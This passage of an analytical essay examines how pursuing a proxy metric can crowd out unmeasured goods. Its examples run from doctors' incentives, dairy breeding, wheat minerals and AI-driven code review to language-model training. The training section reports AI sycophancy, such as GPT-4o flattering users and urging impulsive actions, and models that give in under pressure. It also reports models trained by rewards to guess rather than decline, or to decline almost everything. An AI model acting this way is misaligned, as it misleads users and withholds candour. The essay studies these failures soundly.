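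The review also found that, across 83 rewarded indicators, the median gain over trend was 6.1 points after one year. After three years it was 0.7 points across the 72 indicators that could still be compared, and only 40 of those were above trend. Doran's group had described small harms alongside substantial gains. If the gains mostly faded while the harms remained, it is less clear than they thought that the gains outweighed the harms.

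### Did the doctors run out of time?

The obvious shared resource is the doctor's time with a patient. PNHP's *Successes and failures of pay for performance in the United Kingdom*, a commentary from an American advocacy group, quotes a medical journal article that describes computers repeatedly reminding doctors of boxes to tick, and doctors giving less attention to what patients had come to talk about. This is testimony that the boxes competed with patients' concerns for the doctor's time, without a measurement of the minutes spent on each.

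Three years after the health service stopped paying for 31 indicators, recorded performance on them was a median of 12.8 points below expectation, according to Ho and colleagues. Either doctors did less of this work or they stopped recording it. If lack of time had limited the care that never earned payments, ending the payments should also have freed some time for it. Scotland abolished all of the scheme's incentives in 2016, so it would be a good place to look for a recovery in that care.

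These studies do not establish that the unrewarded care was worth more. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* compared the payments for clinical indicators with estimates of the lives and healthy years that each could save, and found no relation. So the payments were a poor guide to value even among the care they covered. This makes it more plausible that they left out something valuable, but the study did not estimate the value of unrewarded care.

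The earlier trends don't fit well either. Of the 42 indicators, 32 had been improving before the scheme and only eight had held steady. But nobody was watching most of them, since practices did not routinely report performance before 2004 and afterwards reported only what the scheme covered.

Continuity of care, meaning that a patient usually sees the same doctor, is a much better example. Stephen Campbell and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2009 on 42 practices they had studied in 1998, 2003, 2005 and 2007. Continuity was constant until the scheme began, when it dropped and then stayed at the lower level. They found no significant change in patients' reports of access or of how doctors treated them in person, so patients' opinions of their care had not declined in general.

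The scheme may not have caused the drop. Practices also had incentives to offer rapid appointments, and they were running more specialised clinics. A patient who takes the first available appointment, or attends a clinic for one condition, will often see someone unfamiliar. If the push for speed caused the drop, a measured good would still have competed with an omitted one, but the measured good would be speed of access rather than the clinical targets. The claim that continuity was constant is also based on only two surveys, five years apart.

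### More milk, fewer calves

Dairy breeders choose bulls largely by how well their daughters perform. For much of the twentieth century, many national breeding programmes gave great weight to milk yield and little or none to fertility. Cows came to produce far more milk but became harder to get pregnant. In 1998, Wendy Rauw and colleagues reviewed more than 100 studies of such side effects in chickens, pigs and dairy cattle. They attributed the effects to the limited resources an animal has to divide among its bodily functions.

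A cow's energy is almost literally the shared resource in the model. In the weeks after calving, a high-yielding cow puts more energy into milk than she gets from feed. She draws the difference from her body reserves, at about the time when the farmer wants her to conceive again. Well-managed herds can still have both higher milk yields and better fertility than badly managed ones, as van Noordwijk and de Jong's formula predicts when the total supply varies.

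Breeding was not the only possible cause, because over the same decades herds grew, feeding and housing changed, and each worker had more cows to watch for signs of heat. Norwegian breeders included fertility and health in the breeding goal for the Norwegian Red from the 1970s, and the breed kept good fertility while its milk yield rose. But Norwegian herds are small and the breed is different, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the breeding goal.

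The evidence from the United States is more persuasive. Until 2003, when the main American breeding index added a direct measure of fertility, it counted fertility only through how long cows stayed in the herd. The long genetic decline in fertility levelled off and later reversed, in the same country and the same breed. Better breeding methods introduced in those years also made fertility easier to improve, but they would not have improved it if breeders had still been selecting for milk alone.

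Farmers notice when a cow fails to conceive, because it costs them money, so fertility was not an unnoticed baseline like the runner's time with friends. But it declined gradually over decades of breeding for milk, and a farmer might blame a bad year for conception on feed or weather. The American programme's national figures, which breeders used to choose bulls, could not have shown otherwise, because they included no score for the fertility of a bull's daughters before 2003.

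### Wheat with less in each kilogram

The best evidence of a good that held steady for a very long time comes from a field at Rothamsted, north of London. The Broadbalk experiment has grown wheat there since 1843, using varieties typical of English farming in each period, and its staff have dried and stored grain samples every year. In 1968 they switched to modern varieties from the Green Revolution, in which breeders produced shorter plants that put more of their growth into grain.

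In *Evidence of decreasing mineral density in wheat grain* (2008), Fan, Zhao and colleagues analysed 362 of the stored samples, from eight plots with different fertiliser or manure. Concentrations of zinc, iron, copper and magnesium showed no significant trend in most plots from 1845 to 1967, but then fell. By 2000–2005, they were below their earlier averages by 33–49% for zinc, 25–39% for copper, 23–27% for iron and 20–27% for magnesium, depending on the plot. Yields on the fertilised plots rose sharply over the same period.

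At Broadbalk, the stored soil samples rule out the popular explanation that intensive farming had exhausted the soil. Total mineral concentrations had stayed level or risen, and so had the amounts that the researchers could extract with mild solutions, which better reflect what a plant can take up. Zinc in the soil had risen by 40–60% since 1860 even as zinc in the grain fell.

Climate is also a poor explanation for a break in the 1960s, because the site had been warming since the 1870s. The best evidence against it comes from 1988 to 1990, when the staff grew an old long-strawed variety, Squarehead's Master, beside a modern one, Brimstone, in the same soil and weather and with the same fertiliser. Brimstone's grain had 18–29% less of the four minerals, nearly the same gap as between the two historical periods. One pair of varieties can't represent all old and new wheat, but the similarity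 between the two gaps is hard to attribute to chance.

The mechanism differs slightly from the one in the runner's week, because starch and minerals compete for space in the diet rather than in the field. Suppose a new variety doubles the yield but has a quarter less zinc in each kilogram. A hectare then produces 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times as much zinc as before, but a person who eats the same amount of bread gets a quarter less zinc.

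Dilution by higher yields explains only part of the decline. On the plot that never received fertiliser, yields stayed at around one tonne per hectare, yet mineral concentrations fell there too, so the total amount of minerals harvested must also have fallen. Fan and colleagues think the short plants send more of the products of photosynthesis to the grain without a matching increase in the minerals moved from leaves and stems. Their statistical analysis supports a role for both yield and the share of the plant that becomes grain, but together these explained only 33–56% of the variation in mineral concentrations.

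The extra grain was worth more than the minerals to people short of food, and the Green Revolution helped relieve shortages that would otherwise have been much larger. Well-fed people gain little from more starch but can still lack minerals. In a British survey of 2000–01, a quarter of women got so little iron from food that they were at high risk of deficiency.

Even for them, the wheat accounts for a small part of the problem. Bread supplied 11% of the zinc in British diets. If bread had contained a third more zinc, enough to reverse a fall of a quarter, total zinc intake would have been less than 4% higher. All cereal products together supplied 25%, so the effect could be about twice as large if every cereal had changed in the same way. The Broadbalk measurements are also for whole grain, whereas most people eat white flour. However, the grain's iron and zinc had also fallen relative to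 phytate, a compound that makes both harder to absorb, so the nutritional loss may exceed the fall in concentration.

The minerals meet the condition about history almost perfectly. Their levels stayed steady for about 120 years, and breeders concentrated on yield. Food composition tables existed, but they often relied on a few samples of unknown variability, from places and methods that changed between editions. The decline at Broadbalk had been under way for about 40 years when the study appeared, and researchers could date it only because the old grain was still in storage.

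### A software company doubles its output

A software company is a harder test of the model because its records include both the target and much of the work that the target left out. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set engineers the goal of doubling their productivity within a year by using AI tools. Productivity was measured as the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can inspect before it is merged into the main program.

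He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. Among developers with at least three active months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. The researchers could not assign AI tools at random. Comparing developers with colleagues in the same month gave a smaller estimate of the effect of AI use, about 1.46 times as many pull requests.

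The engineers don't seem to have gamed the target. The easy way to game it would have been to split work into smaller pieces, but the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Output barely changed when the company announced the goal. Each developer's output rose when they began using the tools and kept rising as they used them more. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. This shows that the developers really were producing more code, but not how useful the added code was.

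The company's number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The number that a human reviewed therefore grew by a factor of roughly 2.4, and the number that drew a written comment by roughly 1.7.

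| For every 100 pull requests at the start | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a human | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any human | 11 | 99 |

The total amount of careful review grew by about two-thirds, and the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month. So writing code didn't take hours away from careful review the way running took hours from friends. Careful review was diluted, like the minerals in wheat, because the measured good, code output, grew faster. The number of changes that no human had read rose about ninefold.

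Reviewers' attention was scarce. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of carefully reviewed changes took at least 63 hours from first commit to merging. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up mainly by letting more changes bypass the queue for careful review. Automated reviewers covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

It is much less clear that anything of value was lost. The proportion of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate fell only from 91% to 85%, although it is a weak measure of quality once reviewing has become more lenient. He and colleagues found that in the week after an AI-written change, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code, but also more likely to open a new feature there. The two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points,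 so these developers were busier in general, not especially busy fixing mistakes.

Automated review may have been an adequate substitute, in which case less human reading saves time without letting through errors that a hurried colleague would have caught. But the quality measures cover short periods and miss undiscovered defects, service failures and how hard the code will be to maintain. Review also teaches colleagues how the program works, and the number of reversed changes doesn't measure whether they still understand it. For now, the case supports the claim that pursuing a target can reduce something the target omits, but it gives no evidence that progress toward the true goal suffered.

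The history also doesn't fit the explanation of an unnoticed baseline, because the company's code-hosting system had recorded every review. A manager who wanted to know whether people were still reading the code could have looked it up.

### How well the cases meet the conditions

Wheat and cattle are the clearest cases on motive. The doctors and software engineers had targets to meet, and the doctors' pay depended on theirs, so they are among the honest workers the multitask model covers. On all three conditions together, wheat is the strongest case and software the weakest.

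| Case | Shared resource | Omitted good worth more? | Steady and unwatched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Wheat minerals | Space in the diet | For some well-fed people | Yes, for about 120 years |
| 2. Cattle fertility | The cow's energy | Probably, at high yields | Poorly tracked, but not steady |
| 3. General practice | Doctors' time, probably | Unknown | Continuity steady; most other care improving |
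| 4. Code review | Reviewers' attention | Unknown | No, the records existed |

The order of the top two, wheat and cattle, is debatable. Cattle fit the condition about resources better, since a cow uses the same energy for milk and pregnancy. American breeders' decision to give fertility a direct weight also suggests that they had come to think it was worth giving up some milk for. Wheat ranks higher because its long steady record was measured rather than assumed, and because growing two varieties side by side ruled out most other explanations.

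General practice would rank second if continuity of care were the only omitted good and if someone showed that patients lost more from seeing unfamiliar doctors than they gained from the targets. The software case could also move up if there were evidence of harm in the code that nobody read, such as more failures or slower repairs than in code a colleague had read carefully.

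## Does it happen when language models are trained?

The effects of a proxy metric are easier to test in language models than in medical practice, where nobody can repeat the 2000s without the doctors' targets. Researchers can copy a model, train the copies in ways that differ in one respect, and ask each copy the same questions. The best evidence comes from two such experiments, one on friendliness and one on mathematics, and from OpenAI's account of a chatbot update that it withdrew within days.

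### How training makes a proxy

Developers first train a language model to predict the text in a very large collection. They then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Many go on to use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, each answer gets a score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from people's ratings, a second model that predicts those ratings, or an automatic check, such as whether a final number matches an answer key.

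All these scores are proxies. A rating records what someone thought of an answer at the time, and an answer key covers only questions that have a correct answer. Developers therefore often combine several scores. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe and whether users like them, and that the relative weights of these signals shape the finished model's behavior.

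### What is scarce in training?

Training has no limit as obvious as the runner's 20 free hours, but the model's capacity to change could be a similar limit. Fine-tuning adjusts the same parameters the model uses for everything else, so teaching it one thing can make it worse at another. The length of an answer is also limited. If a reply has to fit into 100 words and 60 of them offer reassurance, only 40 remain for the facts. Some goals can't be combined at all. For example, a reply to a maths problem can't both give a number and decline to give one.

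The weights in a combined score might also act as a shared resource, because they add up to 1. Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot could reply in three ways.

| Reply | Quality | User approval | Score at 80% quality, 20% approval | Score at 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest but blunt | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Honest and kind | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

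The flattering reply outscores the blunt one once the weight on quality drops below about 64%. But the honest and kind reply outscores the flattering one whenever quality has any weight. A reply can gain approval without giving up honesty, whereas an hour spent running leaves one less hour for friends. The weights matter here only if the model can't write the honest and kind reply or hardly ever tries it during training.

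The shared resource in training is therefore often an analogy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed a cost that rises with every good, and Wang and Huang's theorem assumes a limited supply of effort, but neither pair measured such a limit in a language model, so we have to check each case for competition between goods.

A later model that improves on both goods is evidence against a fixed trade-off, but the goods may still compete. The newer model may have more of whatever is scarce, just as the second runner had more of both goods in weeks with more free time. Comparing two ways of training the same model is a fairer test.

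### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

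The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check", and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had earlier blamed too much focus on short-term feedback in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

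Before launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the launch because of the users' reaction. None of the evaluations it used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

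The omitted good was candour, and OpenAI already knew that it mattered. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. They were better informed than the runner in that respect, but they had no measure of candour to weigh against the favourable figures.

OpenAI's account makes a weighting problem plausible but doesn't prove it, because it gives no measurements of sycophancy before or after the update and doesn't separate the effects of the changes. The rollback also doesn't show that the model could have had both candour and users' approval. Test users had liked the new version, so restoring the old one may have given up some approval to regain candour.

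Approval and candour do compete for some users. If someone will press thumbs-up only when the model endorses a mistake, no honest reply can get that person's approval. OpenAI didn't report how common this is. If a user would also have been happy with an honest and kind reply, the flattery wasn't needed for approval and was a fault in the training.

Ratings may also get too much blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) applied three sycophancy tests to three open models whose developers had released copies from each stage of training. After fine-tuning on example answers but before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

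One test measures social sycophancy, such as validating people whom others had judged to be in the wrong. The score of OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 52.9% to 83.9% during fine-tuning on examples, then to 87.9% with preference training. Training on automatic checks is not necessarily safer than training on ratings. OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions 81.8% of the time after preference training and 93.5% after a further stage of reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but at the same stage the rate for another model, Tülu 3, rose by only 1.5 points.

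These findings are compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a developer can start with a model that is already sycophantic and make it more so by changing the weights. The three models are also small, and their preference data didn't come from ChatGPT's buttons. But Yang and colleagues give a good reason to examine the example answers developers choose as well as the people who rate the results.

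OpenAI withdrew the update, but milder sycophancy is still common. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports that every model it tested gave users more supporting than opposing considerations. It compares the models by release date and finds no significant trend since 2024. Whether a particular new model has improved can depend on the test. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) describes a study that tested ten models under pushback in medical conversations and ranked them differently from an earlier test.

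### Friendlier models that make more mistakes

A model could in principle sound friendlier without changing the facts it gives. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested what happens in practice. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten answers, including GPT-4o itself. The smallest was Llama-8b, with 8 billion parameters.

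Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.43 points, from starting rates between 4% and 35%. The abstract reports larger rises, of 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer.

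Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations:

- General ability: the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The exception was Llama-8b, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- Length: warm answers averaged 734 characters, against 877 for the originals. Allowing for this reduced the rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.
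- Fine-tuning itself: they trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold, direct style. Error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower.
- Method: asking for warmth in the model's instructions, with no extra training, caused similar but smaller and less consistent losses.

Lack of space can't explain much of the loss, because the warm answers were shorter than the originals and could have been longer. In an example from the preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), a warm version of Mistral Small was asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. It apologised for a mix-up and named John Swinney. The right answer was Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded, and it would have taken no more space.

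The cold control is the best evidence that warmth itself caused the damage. But Ibrahim and colleagues acknowledge that the cold answers may have differed from the warm ones in other ways, and they didn't train any model on the original, unrewritten answers.

### Was warmth to blame?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) added that missing comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the training set with 15,870 conversations and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters, once on the original answers and once on warm rewrites. Both versions became less accurate on three of the tests Ibrahim and colleagues had used.

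| Test | Average loss with original answers | Average loss with warm answers |
|---|---|---|
| Common falsehoods | 7.0 points | 5.7 points |
| Trivia | 7.0 points | 6.7 points |
| Medical questions | 5.0 points | 5.3 points |

The average loss across the three tests was 6.3 points without any change of tone and 5.9 points with warmth. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to a mismatch between the long, varied conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests.

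The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Shi and colleagues trained only small models, on about ten times as many conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues ran their cold control on three larger models, and the only model in their study that lost general knowledge was the smallest. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of two of the tests, while Ibrahim and colleagues had the models write their own answers. Heavy training on unsuitable data may harm a small model whatever the tone. If so, the model's limited capacity to change really is a shared resource. With lighter training of larger models, the tone itself seems to matter.

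Shi and colleagues also showed that the loss is largely avoidable. They made a smaller training set of 4,803 examples suited to the tests and had GPT-4o write the answers warmly. After this training, Llama and DeepSeek gave more empathetic counselling answers and lost at most 2 points on the same three factual tests. The method didn't work on the third model, Qwen, which gave less empathetic answers.

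However, all three models scored lower on a test of whether they stay honest under pressure when every training answer was warm than when the tone varied with the task. The varied version of the training set was direct for mathematics, firm where users might want agreement, and warm for emotional support. Llama, for instance, scored 0.27 with the uniformly warm version and 0.42 with the varied one. The test has only 125 questions, so the smallest of the three gaps could be due to chance.

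Instructions had a similar effect. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in all its answers, its trivia score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Telling it to be warm only with emotional content produced the best trivia score of the eight instructions they tried, but improved its counselling answers less.

The conflict between warmth and accuracy therefore seems to come more from poor training than from the two goods themselves. Agreeing with a user who is wrong makes a model less accurate, but a friendly model doesn't have to agree. *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* (2026) tested six commercial models on users who wanted approval for a premature decision. Claude Opus, unlike the other five, became more cautious when the user seemed emotionally vulnerable. In one conversation it told a distressed user that it valued their conviction but declined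 to call the choice a good one.

Other current models still have trouble combining accuracy with respect for the user's feelings. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used models in simulated conversations where the user kept pressing a point. They scored sycophancy separately from whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings accurately and respectfully. The models tended to give in under sustained pressure, and instructions to put accuracy first made them cold or dismissive.

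Under the scoring rules, a single reply can satisfy both demands despite the apparent trade-off, since it can briefly acknowledge someone's frustration and still disagree firmly. The conversations were also harder than ordinary ones, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two candidates for each scenario and, if a separate model failed only one of them, kept that one.

### Forgetting how to say "I don't know"

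Competition is stricter in mathematics training, because a model can't both answer a question and decline it. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earned 0. All the problems had answers, so declining never earned a point, but even a wild guess might earn one.

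After this training, the models became much less likely to decline questions that had no answer. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30% of a set of unanswerable maths problems before the training and 8% after it. Its rate started low, which limited how far it could fall, just as Neth's people who started with little of the omitted good could lose only a little of it.

Song and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a point for declining those. They made them by having another model delete or blur essential information in ordinary problems. The results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were:

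| Test | Ordinary training | With 10% unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable maths: declined | 8% | 85% |
| Unanswerable factual questions: declined | 9% | 99% |
| School maths: correct | 90% | 85% |
| Mixed maths problems: correct | 72% | 72% |
| 2023 competition problems: correct | 57% | 50% |

The model's average accuracy across all five tests of answerable maths fell by 3.6 points. Ordinary training had therefore removed most of the model's ability to decline while raising its accuracy only slightly. The remedy worked less well for the smallest model, which still declined only 4% of the unanswerable maths problems in the first row and needed a larger share of such problems in training.

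The 99% figure is less impressive than it looks because all the answerable questions in the study were mathematical, so a model that declined every factual question would have scored 100% on that test. Some of the accuracy loss may also have come from faulty examples. Song and colleagues found faults in about 13% of the edited problems they sampled, and some of those may still have been answerable, in which case training penalized the model for answering them.

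A simple calculation shows why adding more unanswerable questions can backfire. Let u be their share of the training set and s the model's chance of solving an answerable one. If the model can't tell the two kinds apart, it earns an average of (1 − u)s by always answering and u by always declining. Declining everything pays better when

u > s/(1 + s).

With s at 0.55, this happens when u is above about 35%. Real models can partly tell which questions are answerable, so they don't have to choose between these extremes. Still, when Song and colleagues made half the training set unanswerable, the accuracy of another of their models, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from about 55% to 45% on answerable problems.

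The scarce resource here is the ability to recognise which questions have answers. A model that did this perfectly could answer every question it knew and decline the rest, so the two goods wouldn't compete. If the model does it poorly, training it to decline more will also make it reject questions it could have answered.

*DeclineCraft* (2026) gives an example of poor recognition. It tested models that answer using retrieved documents, including three that developers had fine-tuned to decline more often. One of the three, Trust-Align 3B, correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%. But it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones, and its accuracy on these fell from 49.1% to 22.7%. The answerable questions it declined were only slightly harder than average, since other models got 65.7% of them right, compared with 68.5% of all answerable questions.

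A badly chosen reward for declining to answer can make a model decline almost every question. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) studies models that search for information before answering. With a fixed reward of just 0.05 for declining, a model trained only by reinforcement learning came to decline 99.9% of the time. By contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *Abstain-R1* (2026) also rewards the model for explaining what it would need to know, which makes declining more useful to the person who asked.

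Other researchers have confirmed the basic problem in newer models. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that training for reasoning made models worse at declining to answer even as their accuracy rose, and that larger models were no better at it. Song and colleagues also cite OpenAI's 2025 system card (a published safety report) for o3 and o4-mini as evidence that reasoning models invent answers more often than other models do. OpenAI was already measuring this, so the loss was visible in this case.

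*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared seven reasoning models with versions trained only to follow instructions, and traced the reasoning models' failure to decline unanswerable questions to their reasoning training. The reasoning models wrote at least as much reasoning about unanswerable questions as about answerable ones. Rewarding them for efficient reasoning improved both their efficiency and their ability to decline when they should. Outsiders can't easily run the same comparison on the largest commercial models, because it requires a copy of the model from before the reasoning training.

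## How can this failure be told apart from the others?

Several kinds of proxy failure can produce similar records, in which the measure rises while something people care about stalls or gets worse. They need different remedies, since hiring more staff helps if two goods compete for staff time but not if the data are invented. The four types in Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy and the failure caused by a shared resource differ in how the goal responds as people push the measure up, and in what happens when someone changes the circumstances.

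| Failure | As people pursue the measure | Telling sign |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The goal gains less than the measure | Gains fall short, but there is no decline |
| Extremal | The relation changes at unusual values | It changes there even with ample resources |
| Causal | The measure moves without the goal | Moving the measure directly never helped |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals raises the measure | The failure shrinks when the measure is secret |
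| Shared resource | The goal rises until the slack ends, then falls | The rise returns when the resource grows |

Real cases can be less clear-cut than these. A teacher who simply changes students' grades fits the causal row exactly, because the students learn nothing. But Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a teacher who trains general test-taking skills because they affect scores on two correlated tests. This may improve both scores for a while, even though it probably weakens the correlation between them.

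Hiding a metric from staff does little to distinguish gaming from honest work. If the office that rewards closed cases stopped telling its staff what it counted, cheats would no longer know what to fake, but honest staff would also stop moving their hours away from newcomers. Any improvement would show only that staff had been responding to the measure. Inspecting a sample of closed cases would help more, because honest staff will really have closed theirs.

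The shared-resource pattern also varies in when the decline starts. On the platform with diminishing returns, the true goal kept rising for some time after the slack ended, while for a runner who starts with no slack, it declines from the first added hour. In both cases, more of the resource would let the measured good grow without taking anything from the other goods.

### Is it a kind of extremal failure?

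Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal failure into two kinds. In model insufficiency, the same relation between metric and goal holds everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version that is accurate only near the conditions they have seen. In a change of regime, the relation itself differs from one set of conditions to another.

The runner's 20-hour week fits both descriptions. If we look only at running, the regime changes from U = V + 20 to U = 40 − V once running passes 10 hours. If we look at both goods, U = x + 2y holds throughout, and the runner has learned a simpler formula from weeks in which y was always 10.

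*A Model of Goodhart's Law* (2024), a blog post that grew out of a Stanford course project, lists limited-resource problems among its examples of the extremal mechanism. It measures how well optimisation serves the true goal by the cosine of the angle between the direction of change and the direction in which the goal rises fastest. A failure is extremal if the cosine is negative over some stretch of the optimisation. For the runner, the cosine is 0.45 while slack remains and −0.32 once each added hour is taken from time with friends. The post treats mechanism and motive separately, so a failure can be extremal whether it comes from an honest attempt or deliberate exploitation.

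By these definitions, the runner's failure is a kind of extremal failure, but the name can mislead people into looking for extreme values of the proxy. If a new job cut the runner's free time to 12 hours, going from 2 hours of running to 3 would lower U from 22 to 21. The runner has often run for 3 hours, but 9 hours with friends is unusual, and nobody records that time.

The turning point also moves with the amount of the resource. It comes at 10 hours of running in a 20-hour week and at 20 hours in a 30-hour week. By contrast, spending more on windmills doesn't move the atmospheric boundary layer, where Manheim and Garrabrant's rule about wind and altitude stops working. This difference is a good reason to treat competition for a resource as a separate case in practice.

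### Three tests on the runner's week

Suppose the runner has reached 14 hours of running and 6 with friends, and U has fallen to 26. One explanation is that running has displaced time with friends. Another is that the runner is exhausted. In that case, time with friends doesn't affect U, everything else in life contributes a steady 20, and each hour of running adds 1 up to 10 hours and takes away 1 after that. Both explanations fit every week so far, but they predict different results if the runner changed one thing at a time.

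| Change from x = 14, y = 6 | New x | New y | U if the goods compete | U if exhaustion is to blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarge the week by 4 hours and spend them running | 18 | 6 | 30 | 22 |
| Hold y fixed and run 2 hours less | 12 | 6 | 24 | 28 |
| Hold x fixed and see friends 1 hour less | 14 | 5 | 24 | 26 |

We can test for this failure by adding free hours to the week, even if we don't know what the proxy has left out. The runner could pay someone to do the housework, spend the saved hours running and see whether U starts to rise again. But doing less housework might be pleasant in itself, so U could rise for a reason unrelated to running or friends.

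Holding y fixed shows whether running itself does harm. But the runner would have no reason to protect those 6 hours in particular without already suspecting that time with friends matters. Before the turning point, the test is misleading because it only repeats the kind of week that made the proxy look perfect.

Changing y while x stays fixed would have given a warning at the start. With running held at 2 hours, one hour less with friends lowers U from 22 to 20. This shows how much an hour with friends is worth, which could not be identified from the old diary. If the weekly scores have random error with a standard deviation of 1, eight ordinary weeks and eight weeks with one hour less with friends give an estimate with a standard error of 0.5. Getting the same precision from natural variation of six minutes a week took 400 weeks.

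The result applies only near the level the runner tests. If the last remaining hour with friends is worth far more than the tenth, a small cut from 10 hours will understate the harm of losing them all. Cutting the omitted good is also unacceptable in many settings, such as when it would mean neglecting patients to measure the value of their care. A health service could instead give some practices longer appointments and see whether the unrewarded care recovers there.

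### What web companies learned by slowing their pages

Slowing down a web page is much less troubling, and search companies have done it to find out what speed is worth. Most new features take time to load, and a team that judges a feature by how many people click on it can easily overlook the delay. Hoelzle, in *The Google Gospel of Speed*, describes a "fixed latency budget" (a set allowance for delay) at Google. A team whose feature slows search has to drop it, fix it or make another change that saves more time than the feature adds.

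Ordinary traffic is a poor guide to the value of speed, since people with slow connections may differ from people with fast ones in many other ways. Microsoft therefore deliberately slowed Bing's responses for two weeks, by 100 milliseconds for a random 10% of users and by 250 milliseconds for another 10%. The results implied that each 100 milliseconds of extra speed raised revenue by 0.6%, according to *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2014). An engineer who saved 10 milliseconds would more than cover a year of their employment costs.

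The test was cheap. If each tenth of the users normally brings in a tenth of the revenue, the two delays together cost Bing about 0.2% of its revenue for those two weeks. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) reports that by 2017, a tenth of a second was worth $18 million a year to Bing.

Google ran similar experiments and counted searches instead of revenue. Brutlag (2009), in *Speed Matters for Google Web Search*, reports these results:

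| Delay | Point in the page load | Duration | Daily searches per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | Before the page header | 4 weeks | No effect reported |
| 100 ms | Before the page header | 4 weeks | −0.20% |
| 200 ms | After the page header | 6 weeks | −0.29% |
| 400 ms | After the page header | 6 weeks | −0.59% |
| 200 ms | After the ads | 4 weeks | −0.30% |

The losses grew with exposure. Among people in the 400-millisecond experiment from the beginning, searches were down by 0.44% in the first three weeks and by 0.74% in the next three. A short test can therefore underestimate the value of an omitted good, and Bing's test lasted only two weeks.

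Such an experiment also measures the value of only the particular thing it varies. When Bing delayed only the right-hand side of the page by 250 milliseconds, Kohavi and colleagues found no detectable effect among almost 20 million users. They caution that the value of speed may change as a site gets faster or its audience changes, although tests with different delays suggested that the effect at Bing was roughly linear in the length of the delay.

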